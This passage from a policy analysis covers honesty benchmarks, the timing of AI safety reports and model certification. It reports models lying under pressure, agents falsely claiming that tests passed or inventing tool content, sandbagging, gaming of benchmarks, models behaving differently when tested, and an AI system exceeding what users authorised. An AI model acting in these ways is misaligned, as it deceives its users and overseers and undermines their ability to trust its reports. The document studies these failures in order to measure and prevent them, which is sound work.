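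They propose that each test state a confidence target t in its instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero, the score for declining, only if p is greater than t. A target of 50% gives a penalty of one point, 75% gives three and 90% gives nine. (The paper gives two for 75%, apparently by mistake.) In the example, A's guesses were right one time in seven, so they score better than declining only if the target is below one seventh, or about 14%, which corresponds to the penalty of one sixth.

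The paper proves that guessing raises a model's expected score under right-or-wrong scoring, but it doesn't measure how much of the overconfidence in today's models comes from this rather than from other possible causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. If so, a release standard can limit the rate of false statements but can't require zero. The same article cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true/false questions, so it is reasonable to expect a model to decline some of the questions it would get wrong.

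### SimpleQA and its successors

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024 to test how many short factual questions a model can answer from memory. It soon became a standard test, but it leaned towards certain topics and question formats. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) filtered and edited it down to 1,000 cleaner questions. The tested model answers without web search or other tools, and a second model compares its answer with the correct one. In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led on both versions, ahead of GPT-5, but much newer models have since replaced those two models.

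*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test, built from questions that interested many users. The researchers kept only those that were difficult for models. Wikipedia had to support every answer, so the fact was probably in the model's training data. The answers also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a president names the year.

These tests measure well how much a model remembers. For a release decision about honesty, headline accuracy matters less than how the model handled the questions it couldn't answer. If customers will use the product with web search on, the developer should also test it that way. Search reduces hallucinations, but as Kalai and colleagues point out, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

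### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that penalizes wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A program writes the questions from authoritative sources, then revises or removes any that are ambiguous or too easy. The model gets no tools and is told to answer only if confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

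Another model then grades each answer. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in these four classes, the score and the hallucination rate are:

score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

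The score subtracts one point per error, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct. In the example above, A's rate is 100% (40 out of 40) and B's is 22% (10 out of 45).

When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a score of 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Scores have risen a lot since then. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an updated version without the easiest questions, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

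Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Since its score is 46, it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly two thirds. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, so given its score, it must have got about 59% right and 5% wrong. These two models are a real example of A and B. Fable 5.1 ranks above Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point.

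Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but isn't among the top three on the overall score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. A lawyer who checks every reference might prefer Fable 5.1, while a helpline whose callers will act on the answer might prefer Argon.

Some influential leaderboards now reward abstention. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new version of its main Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. If the hallucination component is 100% minus the hallucination rate, A would earn 6.0 points on the index (0.10 × 60) and B would earn 9.4 (0.10 × 55 + 0.05 × 78). Kalai and colleagues wanted this kind of change to an index on which developers already compete.

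In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) went further with its Decision Index, for models that choose between options. A right answer scores between 50 and 100 and a wrong one between 0 and 50, depending on how confident the model was. A developer that copies this idea should choose a formula that doesn't reward overconfidence. If a right answer given with confidence q scored 50 + 50q and a wrong one 50 − 50q, a model with a 60% chance of being right would average 56 points by reporting 60% confidence and 60 points by claiming to be certain. Basing the score on the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the result avoids this.

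### MASK

A model can know the right answer and give a different one. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested this with 1,500 examples, of which they keep 500 private. Each example concerns a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and the test has three steps:

1. The tester puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, such as writing a press statement for an organisation that would benefit from a false figure. In separate conversations, the tester asks about the same fact three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no facts, there are two more indirect questions.
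2. A second model works out which answer each response commits to. A vague response such as "some people say" commits to nothing.
3. A program compares the answer given under pressure with the neutral answers. If they conflict, the model has lied. A comparison of the neutral answers with the truth gives a separate score for accuracy.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK. In one, the model has already stated a falsehood and has to decide whether to stand by it. In another, the user asks the model to continue a half-finished draft that contains falsehoods.

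In the original results from March 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). These correlations are the best evidence that a capability test can't replace an honesty test.

Newer models do far better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists honesty rates on MASK of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. All three are Anthropic's own results from the spring of 2026.

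At these levels, grading errors start to matter. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, they disagreed with the automatic grader 13.6% of the time, well above the lie rate of a model that lies in 4.6% of cases. Today's grading models are probably better, but a developer that wanted to enforce a limit of 5% would have to check the apparent lies by hand, along with a sample of the answers that passed.

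An evasive model can also get a high honesty score, because MASK counts only outright lies against it. A model that tells the truth in 40 cases out of 100, evades the question in 50 and lies in 10 would score 90%. A developer should publish the share of truthful answers as well. MASK also doesn't cover deception by omission, so it would miss the shop chatbot's failure to mention the recall.

### Sycophancy and agents' reports

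The simplest sycophancy tests ask the same question several times while changing what the user seems to believe. If a model gives a left-wing answer to a user who mentions voting for the left and a right-wing answer to one who mentions voting for the right, it is adapting its views to its audience. User ratings are a poor substitute because, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, people demonstrably prefer responses that agree with them.

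A related test uses questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, when he won it mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of the false premises in Anthropic's test, Opus 4.6 rejected 76.0% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 rejected 56.7%. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these rates aren't comparable with those in its earlier cards. A model may also accept a false premise out of ignorance, so to isolate sycophancy, the tester could first ask which work the prize was for and then count only the cases in which the model knew.

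Personal advice is harder to test because there is often no correct answer to compare it with. Much of the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update appeared in this kind of advice. A tester can show a model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's, and see whether its assessment changes. Someone still has to decide how much extra tact is acceptable when the plan is the user's own.

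Tests of what an agent reports about its own work need less interpretation. The tester can give the agent a programming task on a computer where the code's tests won't run, then compare its final message with the log. If the agent says the tests passed, that claim is false, whatever the model may have believed. In its Mythos Preview card, Anthropic also tests for "input hallucinations", in which Claude claims to have tools it wasn't given or invents the content of a missing file.

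Models can differ greatly in honesty. Digital Applied, citing Anthropic's June 2026 card, reports that 4.6% of Claude Fable 5's code summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% of Sonnet 4.6's. If Fable 5's rate held in everyday use, a programmer who gave the model 20 tasks a day would still get about one dishonest summary daily. The rate could be lower in practice if Anthropic chose tasks that tempt a model to hide a failure.

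### Making honesty a condition of release

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over hallucination and deception, and said it would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch. To check whether these problems can now stop a launch, an outsider would need to know the company's limit for each one, the new model's result, and what happened when a model exceeded the limit.

OpenAI does test for hallucinations, but it publishes too little for such a check. Fortune (2026) quoted Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy as saying that the GPT-6 Astra system card gives "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination test. The card omits even the number of questions, so nobody can work out the margin of error. There also seems to be no public case of OpenAI holding back a model for hallucination or deception. OpenAI may still have kept its promise, because it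 could have found a problem, retrained the model and released the better version without telling anyone, but outsiders currently have no way to verify this.

Anthropic publishes more, and its documents show that it releases models with known honesty problems. Before releasing Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, was "less honest under pressure" than recent Claude models. It more often followed system prompts that told it to assert things it knew were false, if it judged the harm to be low.

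The same model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. It also declined fewer factual questions than the older Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, though within the margin of error. If that score subtracts one point per error, the extra right and wrong answers roughly cancelled out, and a hospital that penalized errors more heavily would have been better off with Mythos 5.

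A rule that no honesty measure may get materially worse could have stopped this release, or at least made Anthropic explain the exception. Anthropic might reasonably have replied that false reports about finished work do more damage than low-harm falsehoods requested by a business. But without a stated rule, customers can't tell how much worse the result would have had to be for Anthropic to delay the model.

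Some tests already treat a false statement as disqualifying. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a benchmark by Harvey, a legal software company, that has 120 private legal tasks. An answer that meets every criterion for good legal work still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. Maiorano's gate applied a similar principle to whole builds when it rejected two for missing sources. A developer could combine the two ideas by blocking a model if too many of its otherwise acceptable answers contain invented facts.

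### Arbitrary limits, evasive models and the problem of belief

Any limit on false answers is partly arbitrary, since an error rate of 4.9% is not meaningfully different from 5.1%. Kalai and colleagues argue that a confidence target can be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, as long as the instructions state it, because the model can then adjust to it and one model may be the best at every target. That is a good defence of the scoring method, but a developer still has to choose the pass mark for a release.

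Zero is the least arbitrary pass mark, because a model that declines every question scores zero at any penalty. A model that scores below zero does more harm than good by answering. With a penalty of one point, A and B both pass. With a penalty of nine points, which might suit questions about drug doses, A scores −300 and B scores −35, so neither should answer such questions without further safeguards. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to set the penalty by real-world harm, because harm depends on the use. But a developer can publish scores at several penalties, and a hospital can then check the one that fits its use.

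Models can also improve some honesty scores by refusing to answer. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, 1%, according to Artificial Analysis. The model has only about a billion parameters, and it probably knows very little and declines most of the questions. Even the combined score had this weakness at first. Jackson and colleagues noted that a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth out of 36 at launch, although none came close to doing this.

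A developer can fix this by setting a minimum for right answers as well as a maximum for wrong ones. If the standard were at least 50 right and at most 15 wrong out of 100, B would pass and A would fail for giving too many wrong answers. A model that declined every question would fail too, because it would have no right answers. A model could also learn to pick out a standard "I don't know" option without learning when it is unsure. Artificial Analysis now uses ten different wordings of that option in its Decision Index, which makes this harder.

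The objection that a language model may not believe anything, and so can't lie, is harder to answer. Ren and colleagues avoid the philosophical question by defining a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say something else. If its neutral answers conflict, they record no belief and don't count the case as a lie. They also leave out prompts that mention new evidence, because these could change the model's belief. A sceptic could still call the result inconsistency rather than lying, but either way, a customer has good reason to complain about a false figure that the model would have got right in a neutral conversation. For an agent's reports, the question of belief is mostly unnecessary, because the reports can be checked against the log.

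A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so a developer should measure how much this changes its honesty results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes the same recommendation for Anthropic's safety tests.

### Which measures could block a release now

Two kinds of test seem mature enough to set an absolute limit today. Factual tests that penalise errors have known answers and thousands of questions, and even the best models still score well below perfect. Checks on an agent's claims about its own work use logs the developer already has, though customers still need a shared public version to compare companies.

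| Property | Test | Use in a release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Factual reliability | AA-Omniscience or similar, plus questions from the declared use | Block: minimum for right answers and maximum for wrong ones |
| An agent's reports on its own work | Final message compared with the log | Block: maximum rate of false claims |
| Lying under pressure | MASK | Block if clearly worse than the previous version, after people have checked the apparent lies |
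| Giving in to a user's mistake | Factual questions with and without the user's wrong opinion | Block if clearly worse than the previous version |
| Calibration | Stated confidence compared with results | Track |
| Flattery in personal advice | The same plan presented as the user's and as someone else's | Track, with a named person who can stop the release |

MASK would be hard to use as an absolute limit until its grading is more reliable, but the developer can score two versions of a model with the same grader and compare the results. The grader's mistakes will then partly cancel out, unless the new version's writing style causes more of them.

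Scores for flattery in personal advice are too subjective to block a release automatically. A developer can instead let expert testers, like the ones who had doubts about the GPT-4o update, delay a release, and can publish how often they do.

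## Whether a preview label postpones safety duties

A preview label warns customers that a model may change or disappear. Some developers have also treated an early release stage as a reason to publish safety results later than they would for a full release. But if a preview is open to everyone, someone seeking help with a cyberattack can use it as easily as a generally available (GA) model. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 started a long public argument about such delays.

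### The missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released the model on 25 March 2025 as experimental, and anyone could use it for free. Google said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published no model card. Transformer's *google breaks its promises*, a newsletter article from the same month, noted that the announcement didn't mention safety. According to TIME, Google then gave the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

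According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Google said on 2 April that a safety report was "forthcoming". The next day, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said there was no model card because the release was experimental. Doshi said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the card at the production launch. The purpose of an experimental release, Doshi added, was to give people limited access, collect their feedback and improve the model. But Google had just opened the model to everyone, so this description did not fit the release as it would a trial with a few thousand testers.

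The card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release and two months before the production launch. Google had run the card's benchmarks on the experimental version and dated the results March 2025, so it could presumably have published them much earlier. The card also gave five results from automated safety tests, all as changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the rate at which text answers broke Google's safety policies had fallen by 3.6 percentage points. The card listed tests Google had used for dangerous capabilities but gave no results for them. On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with those results, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking.

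### Whether Google broke its promises

At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish safety reports for "all new significant model public releases" more powerful than the industry's best. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, report the model's capabilities publicly, and explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments took part in the assessment.

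In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the campaign group PauseAI accuses Google of violating the spirit of the Seoul promise on risk assessment and explicitly breaking the one on outsiders. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians made a similar charge in an open letter. They asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model and commit to a timetable for its safety reports, Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. They also said that calling a publicly accessible model experimental did not remove Google's safety obligations.

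Google rejected the charge. In April it called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate", according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). In August it said it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Google arguably kept to the wording of both promises when it published the model card three weeks late. The White House promise covered public releases, including experimental models that anyone can use, but neither promise set a deadline for publication. Most people would still have expected the card to arrive with the model.

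The charge about outside testers is stronger. Google didn't answer when Fortune asked in April whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. The 28 April update mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google didn't name any until August, when it told TIME that they included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also told TIME that it had given the model to the AI Security Institute after the release, so the institute's findings couldn't have influenced the decision to release it.

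Late testing is more serious than late reporting, because people can use a dangerous model before anyone has discovered the danger. Google says that only the report was late. Its card partly supports this, because it describes safety tests that inform the release decision for every model. But Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, thought the missing results suggested that Google hadn't finished testing. He also offered a more innocent explanation, that Google might now be holding results back until a model reached all its users. Outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was true.

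### Other late and missing reports

OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's card. xAI launched Grok 4 in July without any safety report. Meta published a card for Llama 4, but critics found that it had about as little detail as Google's.

OpenAI skipped the report for GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider the model frontier, but Kahn and Nolan point out that it also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-4o had found certain risks below the level at which it would have withheld the model. Without a report, nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. A developer can therefore excuse a missing report by calling a model experimental or "not frontier", and the developer decides whether either label applies.

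More recent releases show that a developer can publish safety results for a preview. Google published a model card and a report on dangerous capabilities for Gemini 3 Pro, which never left preview. (One complaint on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog was that Google did not name the outside testers.) Anthropic published a system card with honesty results for Claude Mythos Preview, although it had not opened the model to the public.

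Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) report in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that by September 2026, most new models came with some mixture of benchmark results, safety tests and technical reports. They found the results hard to compare because companies run different tests, or use different versions and settings of the same test.

Another problem with Doshi's schedule is that some models never reach a production launch. Gemini 3 Pro never did, and according to a footnote on Google DeepMind's list of cards, the company released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only". If safety reports were due at general availability, Google would never have had to publish one for either model.

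### What triggers the legal duties

Google's promises were voluntary, but some rules now have legal force. None of the main ones starts the clock at general availability:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What triggers the duty | Does a preview label matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; the Commission has enforced these duties since August 2026 | First availability on the EU market | No |
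| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The same as under the Act | No |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Making a new or substantially modified model available to others | No, but there is an exception for evaluation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Applies from 1 January 2027 | The same as in California | The same as in California |

The EU's AI Act applies when a company places a general-purpose model on the market, which the Act defines as the "first making available" of the model there. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that making a model available means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists an API, a download, a cloud service and an application as ways to make a model available. A free public preview from a company like Google would almost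 certainly qualify. The Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, but that exemption ends when the company releases a public preview.

Because the Act refers to the *first* time a model is available, moving an unchanged preview to GA doesn't place it on the market again. If Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro under today's rules, its duties would have begun in March, and the stable label in June would not have added any.

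All providers have to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, have until August 2027 to comply.

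Companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its safety chapter commits signatories, including Google, to prepare a safety report before they place one of the most advanced models on the market, and to give it to the EU's AI Office by then. They can have up to 15 more business days if the AI Office thinks they are acting in good faith and they send an interim report immediately. (Google's 22-day delay in 2025 came to 16 working days.)

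Signatories also have to update the report if something seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. If a change they are making to the model is the cause, they must update the report before customers get the new version. For their most capable models, they must normally update it at least every six months. A preview that stays on sale for nine months, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, could therefore need an update without ever reaching GA. However, the full report goes to the regulator, and the public gets a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

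The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires developers to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" any new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. A model card that contains all this information satisfies these requirements.

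The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model. Doshi's explanation of experimental releases, which emphasizes feedback and improvement, sounds like an attempt to fit this exception, although the law didn't exist at the time. A company would struggle to argue that it gave a model to hundreds of millions of people mainly to evaluate it, especially after saying it wanted them to have it as soon as possible. The exception is much more plausible for a release to 50 security researchers. Cases in between are harder, such as a preview for 5,000 businesses that pay for the model and also send feedback. An experimental label might help the company's argument in such a case, but it wouldn't settle the matter.

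The phrase "substantially modified" also leaves developers some freedom, because each large developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. When Google replaced the March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the May version, customers saw large differences in some tasks. Under California's law, Google could still have decided that the change was too small to require a new report, if that was consistent with its framework.

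New York's *Transparency requirements* (New York State Senate, 2026) uses the same words about deployment and modification. It also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large company may not even develop a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), the state opened its registration portal in November, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar Illinois law takes effect in 2027.

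These state laws cover a narrow kind of safety. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that invents drug doses for individual patients would probably fall outside this definition. The laws also let a large developer choose the thresholds for its models, though it has to follow its own framework and report the results honestly.

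### Why the tests should come before a public preview

The main argument for testing before a public preview is that the risk depends on who can use a model and what it can do. Suppose, as an invented example, that one user in ten million would use an unsafe model to cause serious damage. Among 300 million users there would be about 30 such people, whether the model was labelled experimental or stable. Among 500 users, the chance of even one would be about one in 20,000.

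A preview label can still reduce some risks by changing how people behave. A software company that sees the label may keep the model out of its payroll system. This works when the person who reads the warning is also the one a failure would harm. But if somebody uses a preview model to break into a hospital's computers, the label doesn't protect the patients, who never agreed to take part in a test. The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, who signed the parliamentarians' letter, made this point with the example of a carmaker that asks the public for feedback when its car hits pedestrians.

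Testing before release can also lead a developer to hold back a model. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. According to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the concerns included whether the model stayed within what users had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done. This is the closest public case of OpenAI holding back a model over honesty, although an inaccurate report isn't necessarily deceptive. If OpenAI had first released the model to everyone as a preview, people who had connected it to their files and accounts would have been exposed to these risks.

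Requiring the report on release day may lead staff to rush the tests, or to spend the last week writing when they should be investigating an odd result. A fixed period after release, such as a month, would give them time to write a better report. A developer can also avoid the rush by postponing the release, though this is expensive when a competitor is about to launch. A sensible compromise would be to require the dangerous-capability test results and the reasons for the decision on release day, and allow a few more weeks for the full technical report. Google's card of 16 April would have failed even this lower standard, because it lacked the dangerous-capability results.

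Another objection is that testing at public release is too late for some risks, because a company's staff may use a powerful model for months beforehand and thieves could steal its weights. California's law partly deals with this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The objection is a good reason to start testing earlier, but it doesn't support waiting until after a public preview.

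### When a limited preview makes a model safer

If a developer had to finish every safety test before anyone outside the company used the model, outside testers could never take part. Some faults appear only in realistic conditions. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science who commented on OpenAI's decision, noted that researchers can't always predict how a group of AI agents will behave by testing them one at a time. A small preview lets the developer look for such problems while it can still withdraw the model from everyone who has it.

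A model's dangerous abilities can be a reason to release it first as a limited preview. If a model is very good at finding security holes, the people who maintain widely used software can use early access to repair those holes before attackers have the same tool. Google gave a small group early access to Gemini 4 Argon partly for this kind of defensive work. Making everyone wait for the complete safety report could leave the software vulnerable for longer.

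These benefits depend on the developer knowing who the users are, restricting what they can do, watching for misuse and being able to cut off access. A waiting list that accepts anyone with an email address doesn't meet these conditions. The developer should also run its own tests for dangerous capabilities before the preview starts, since a vetted user can still make a mistake or have an account stolen. It should gather more evidence as the preview grows, and have the outside testers' results before the public gets access. Google did the reverse with Gemini 2.5 Pro, releasing it to the public before giving it to the AI Security Institute.

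### What general availability can add on safety

If a developer has done all this, the GA label shouldn't be the first sign that a model has passed its tests for dangerous capabilities, because a public preview may already have had millions of users by then. The developer can instead use the label to tell customers what it has learned since the preview began, such as how often people got round the safeguards, how often the model refused harmless requests, and which faults the developer fixed.

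A stable label can also confirm that the safety results apply to the version on sale. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting test results, asks developers whether they produced their results on "model versions different from the released model" and whether they ran tests they did not report. These questions matter most when a model has changed during its preview. Gemini 2.5 Pro had three public versions between March and June 2025, so a customer in June needed to know which version each safety result came from.

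## Who should certify a model, and the case against certification

If a stable label identified the exact version somebody had tested and the standards it had met, it would be a certificate of behaviour. The argument for such a label has four premises:

1. Customers rely on the label when they choose a model.
2. The developer can check a model more cheaply than its customers can.
3. Somebody can measure the chosen properties well enough to set a pass mark.
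4. The benefit of checking exceeds the cost, including any delay to the release.

If all four are true, the label should state what somebody checked and that the model passed.

### Whether customers rely on the label

Improving the label would achieve little if buyers ignore it, and many experienced customers do. UiPath runs its own tests on models that their developers already call generally available, and one business used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as its core decision criterion even though the model was labeled "preview."

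By contrast, a customer without a testing team, such as a two-person company that sells a booking chatbot to dentists, will probably pick a model that the provider recommends for production. There is little direct evidence on how many customers choose this way. Today's labels mostly concern dates and support, so buyers have no reason to rely on them for accuracy. Their current behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a label backed by test results.

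### Whether the developer can check more cheaply

Customers have to test a model for their own use anyway. A Scottish law firm can't judge how the model handles Scottish contracts from a developer's results on English ones, so a certificate might just add a second set of tests.

Sharing the general part of the work still saves a lot of time. Suppose 1,000 law firms each check 300 contract summaries, at ten minutes a summary. That takes each firm 50 hours, or 50,000 hours in total. If the developer checks 300 summaries once and publishes the results, each firm might check only 30 of its own contracts, which takes five hours. The total is 50 + 1,000 × 5 = 5,050 hours.

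Ordinary customers can't run some checks because they don't get the necessary access to the model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave some outside assessors its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Assessors used it to look for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, because some cases might be visible only there. Other assessors tested models with the safeguards removed.

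### Whether anyone can measure the right properties

A certificate for a language model has to be limited to declared uses, because no set of tests covers everything people do with the model. A kettle maker knows that people will use the kettle to boil water, but people use the same language model to draft wills, sort invoices and play characters in games.

A fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to train for the test. A developer that trains a model on thousands of varied contracts to pass a contract test has improved the product, but training for a test can also raise the score without improving the skill. A certifier can keep its questions secret and replace them regularly, but to test a closed model it has to send them to the developer's servers. OpenAI gives some assessors "zero-data retention", which means it doesn't store what they send, but the certifier has to trust OpenAI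 to keep to this.

Cotra (2026), who works at the non-profit METR, makes a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*: it is too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra thinks these claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. A good result on an alignment benchmark may only show that training taught the model to game it. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence instead. Rival companies could then copy what works, scientists outside the industry could form their own views, and everyone could see which evaluators were good.

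Cotra's objection seems right for loss of control, because a certifier would be passing models on a question that nobody yet knows how to answer. The objection is much weaker for ordinary reliability, since anyone can look up whether a cited court case exists, and an agent's log shows whether it ran the tests. But Cotra's remedy would improve these certificates too. If a certifier published a sample of the questions, answers and grades, other people could challenge a pass they thought was undeserved.

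Another objection is that testers look at a model too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Its main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem, since it arose much earlier in development.

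Periodic assessments of a whole company are better suited to such risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using themselves. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the assessment. For a customer's simpler question, such as how often a model invents citations, the finished version is the right thing to test.

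### Whether the benefit exceeds the delay

Providers sometimes replace a model before an outside assessor could finish a thorough study of it. Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. If every release had to wait for a review like this, some models would be out of date before they went on sale.

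Automated tests take hours or days, and the case for waiting that long is much better. Suppose a model gives a million answers a day, and a new version would lower its error rate by two percentage points. Each day of delay then costs 20,000 extra wrong answers, and a week costs 140,000. Suppose also that some new versions have a hidden fault that raises the error rate by ten points for 30 days, until the developer fixes it. Each such fault causes three million wrong answers. A week of testing is worthwhile if the share of releases in which it stops such a fault is more than about:

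140,000 / 3,000,000 ≈ 4.7%

That is one release in 21, while a one-day test would need to stop only one in 150. OpenAI had to withdraw one GPT-4o update in a year with five major ones. One case is too few to estimate a rate, but it suggests that one in 21 is not an absurdly high threshold.

The calculation gives every wrong answer the same weight. A longer delay is easier to justify where a mistake does lasting harm, as with drug doses. But if the new version fixes a dangerous fault in the old one, the developer should release it immediately and leave certification until later.

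### False confidence and legal exposure

A school that sees "certified" next to a model's name may assume that somebody has tested it on homework, even if the certificate covers only coding. The word "stable" already misleads people in this way. Naming the tested use in the label would help, although some people will notice only the word "certified".

A developer's lawyers may also prefer a vague label. A disappointed customer would struggle to prove that a model wasn't "production-ready". The complaint is much clearer if the developer promised that fewer than 1% of answers would contain an invented citation and the customer finds them in 3%. Some companies might avoid this risk by certifying nothing.

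The wording can reduce this risk. "This version invented a citation in two of 1,000 answers on 3 November" describes a past test, so the developer is mainly at risk if it misreported the result. Developers already publish statements like this in model cards. A promise about the error rate in every customer's product is a warranty, which few developers would want to give.

A developer with an outside certificate could also blame the certifier if something went wrong. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) rejects this in advance: "The safety of our models remains our responsibility."

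### A narrower certificate

Most of these objections apply to a broad, permanent certificate. A narrower one would cover declared uses of one exact version until a set date. For example, it might cover a named snapshot, at the default settings, for matching German and English invoices to purchase orders until 31 May 2027.

A certificate should have an expiry date even if the snapshot's weights never change, because the provider may change the serving software and the test questions may leak. The right answers also change, so a model that got tax questions right in March may get them wrong once the new tax year starts. The certificate should end early if the provider points the model's name to a different snapshot.

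A narrow certificate helps fewer people, and customers would have to read its terms. It is still more useful than a general claim of readiness, which customers cannot check or apply to a particular job.

### Who could issue a certificate

Six kinds of organisation could do it, and each has an obvious weakness:

| Certifier | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
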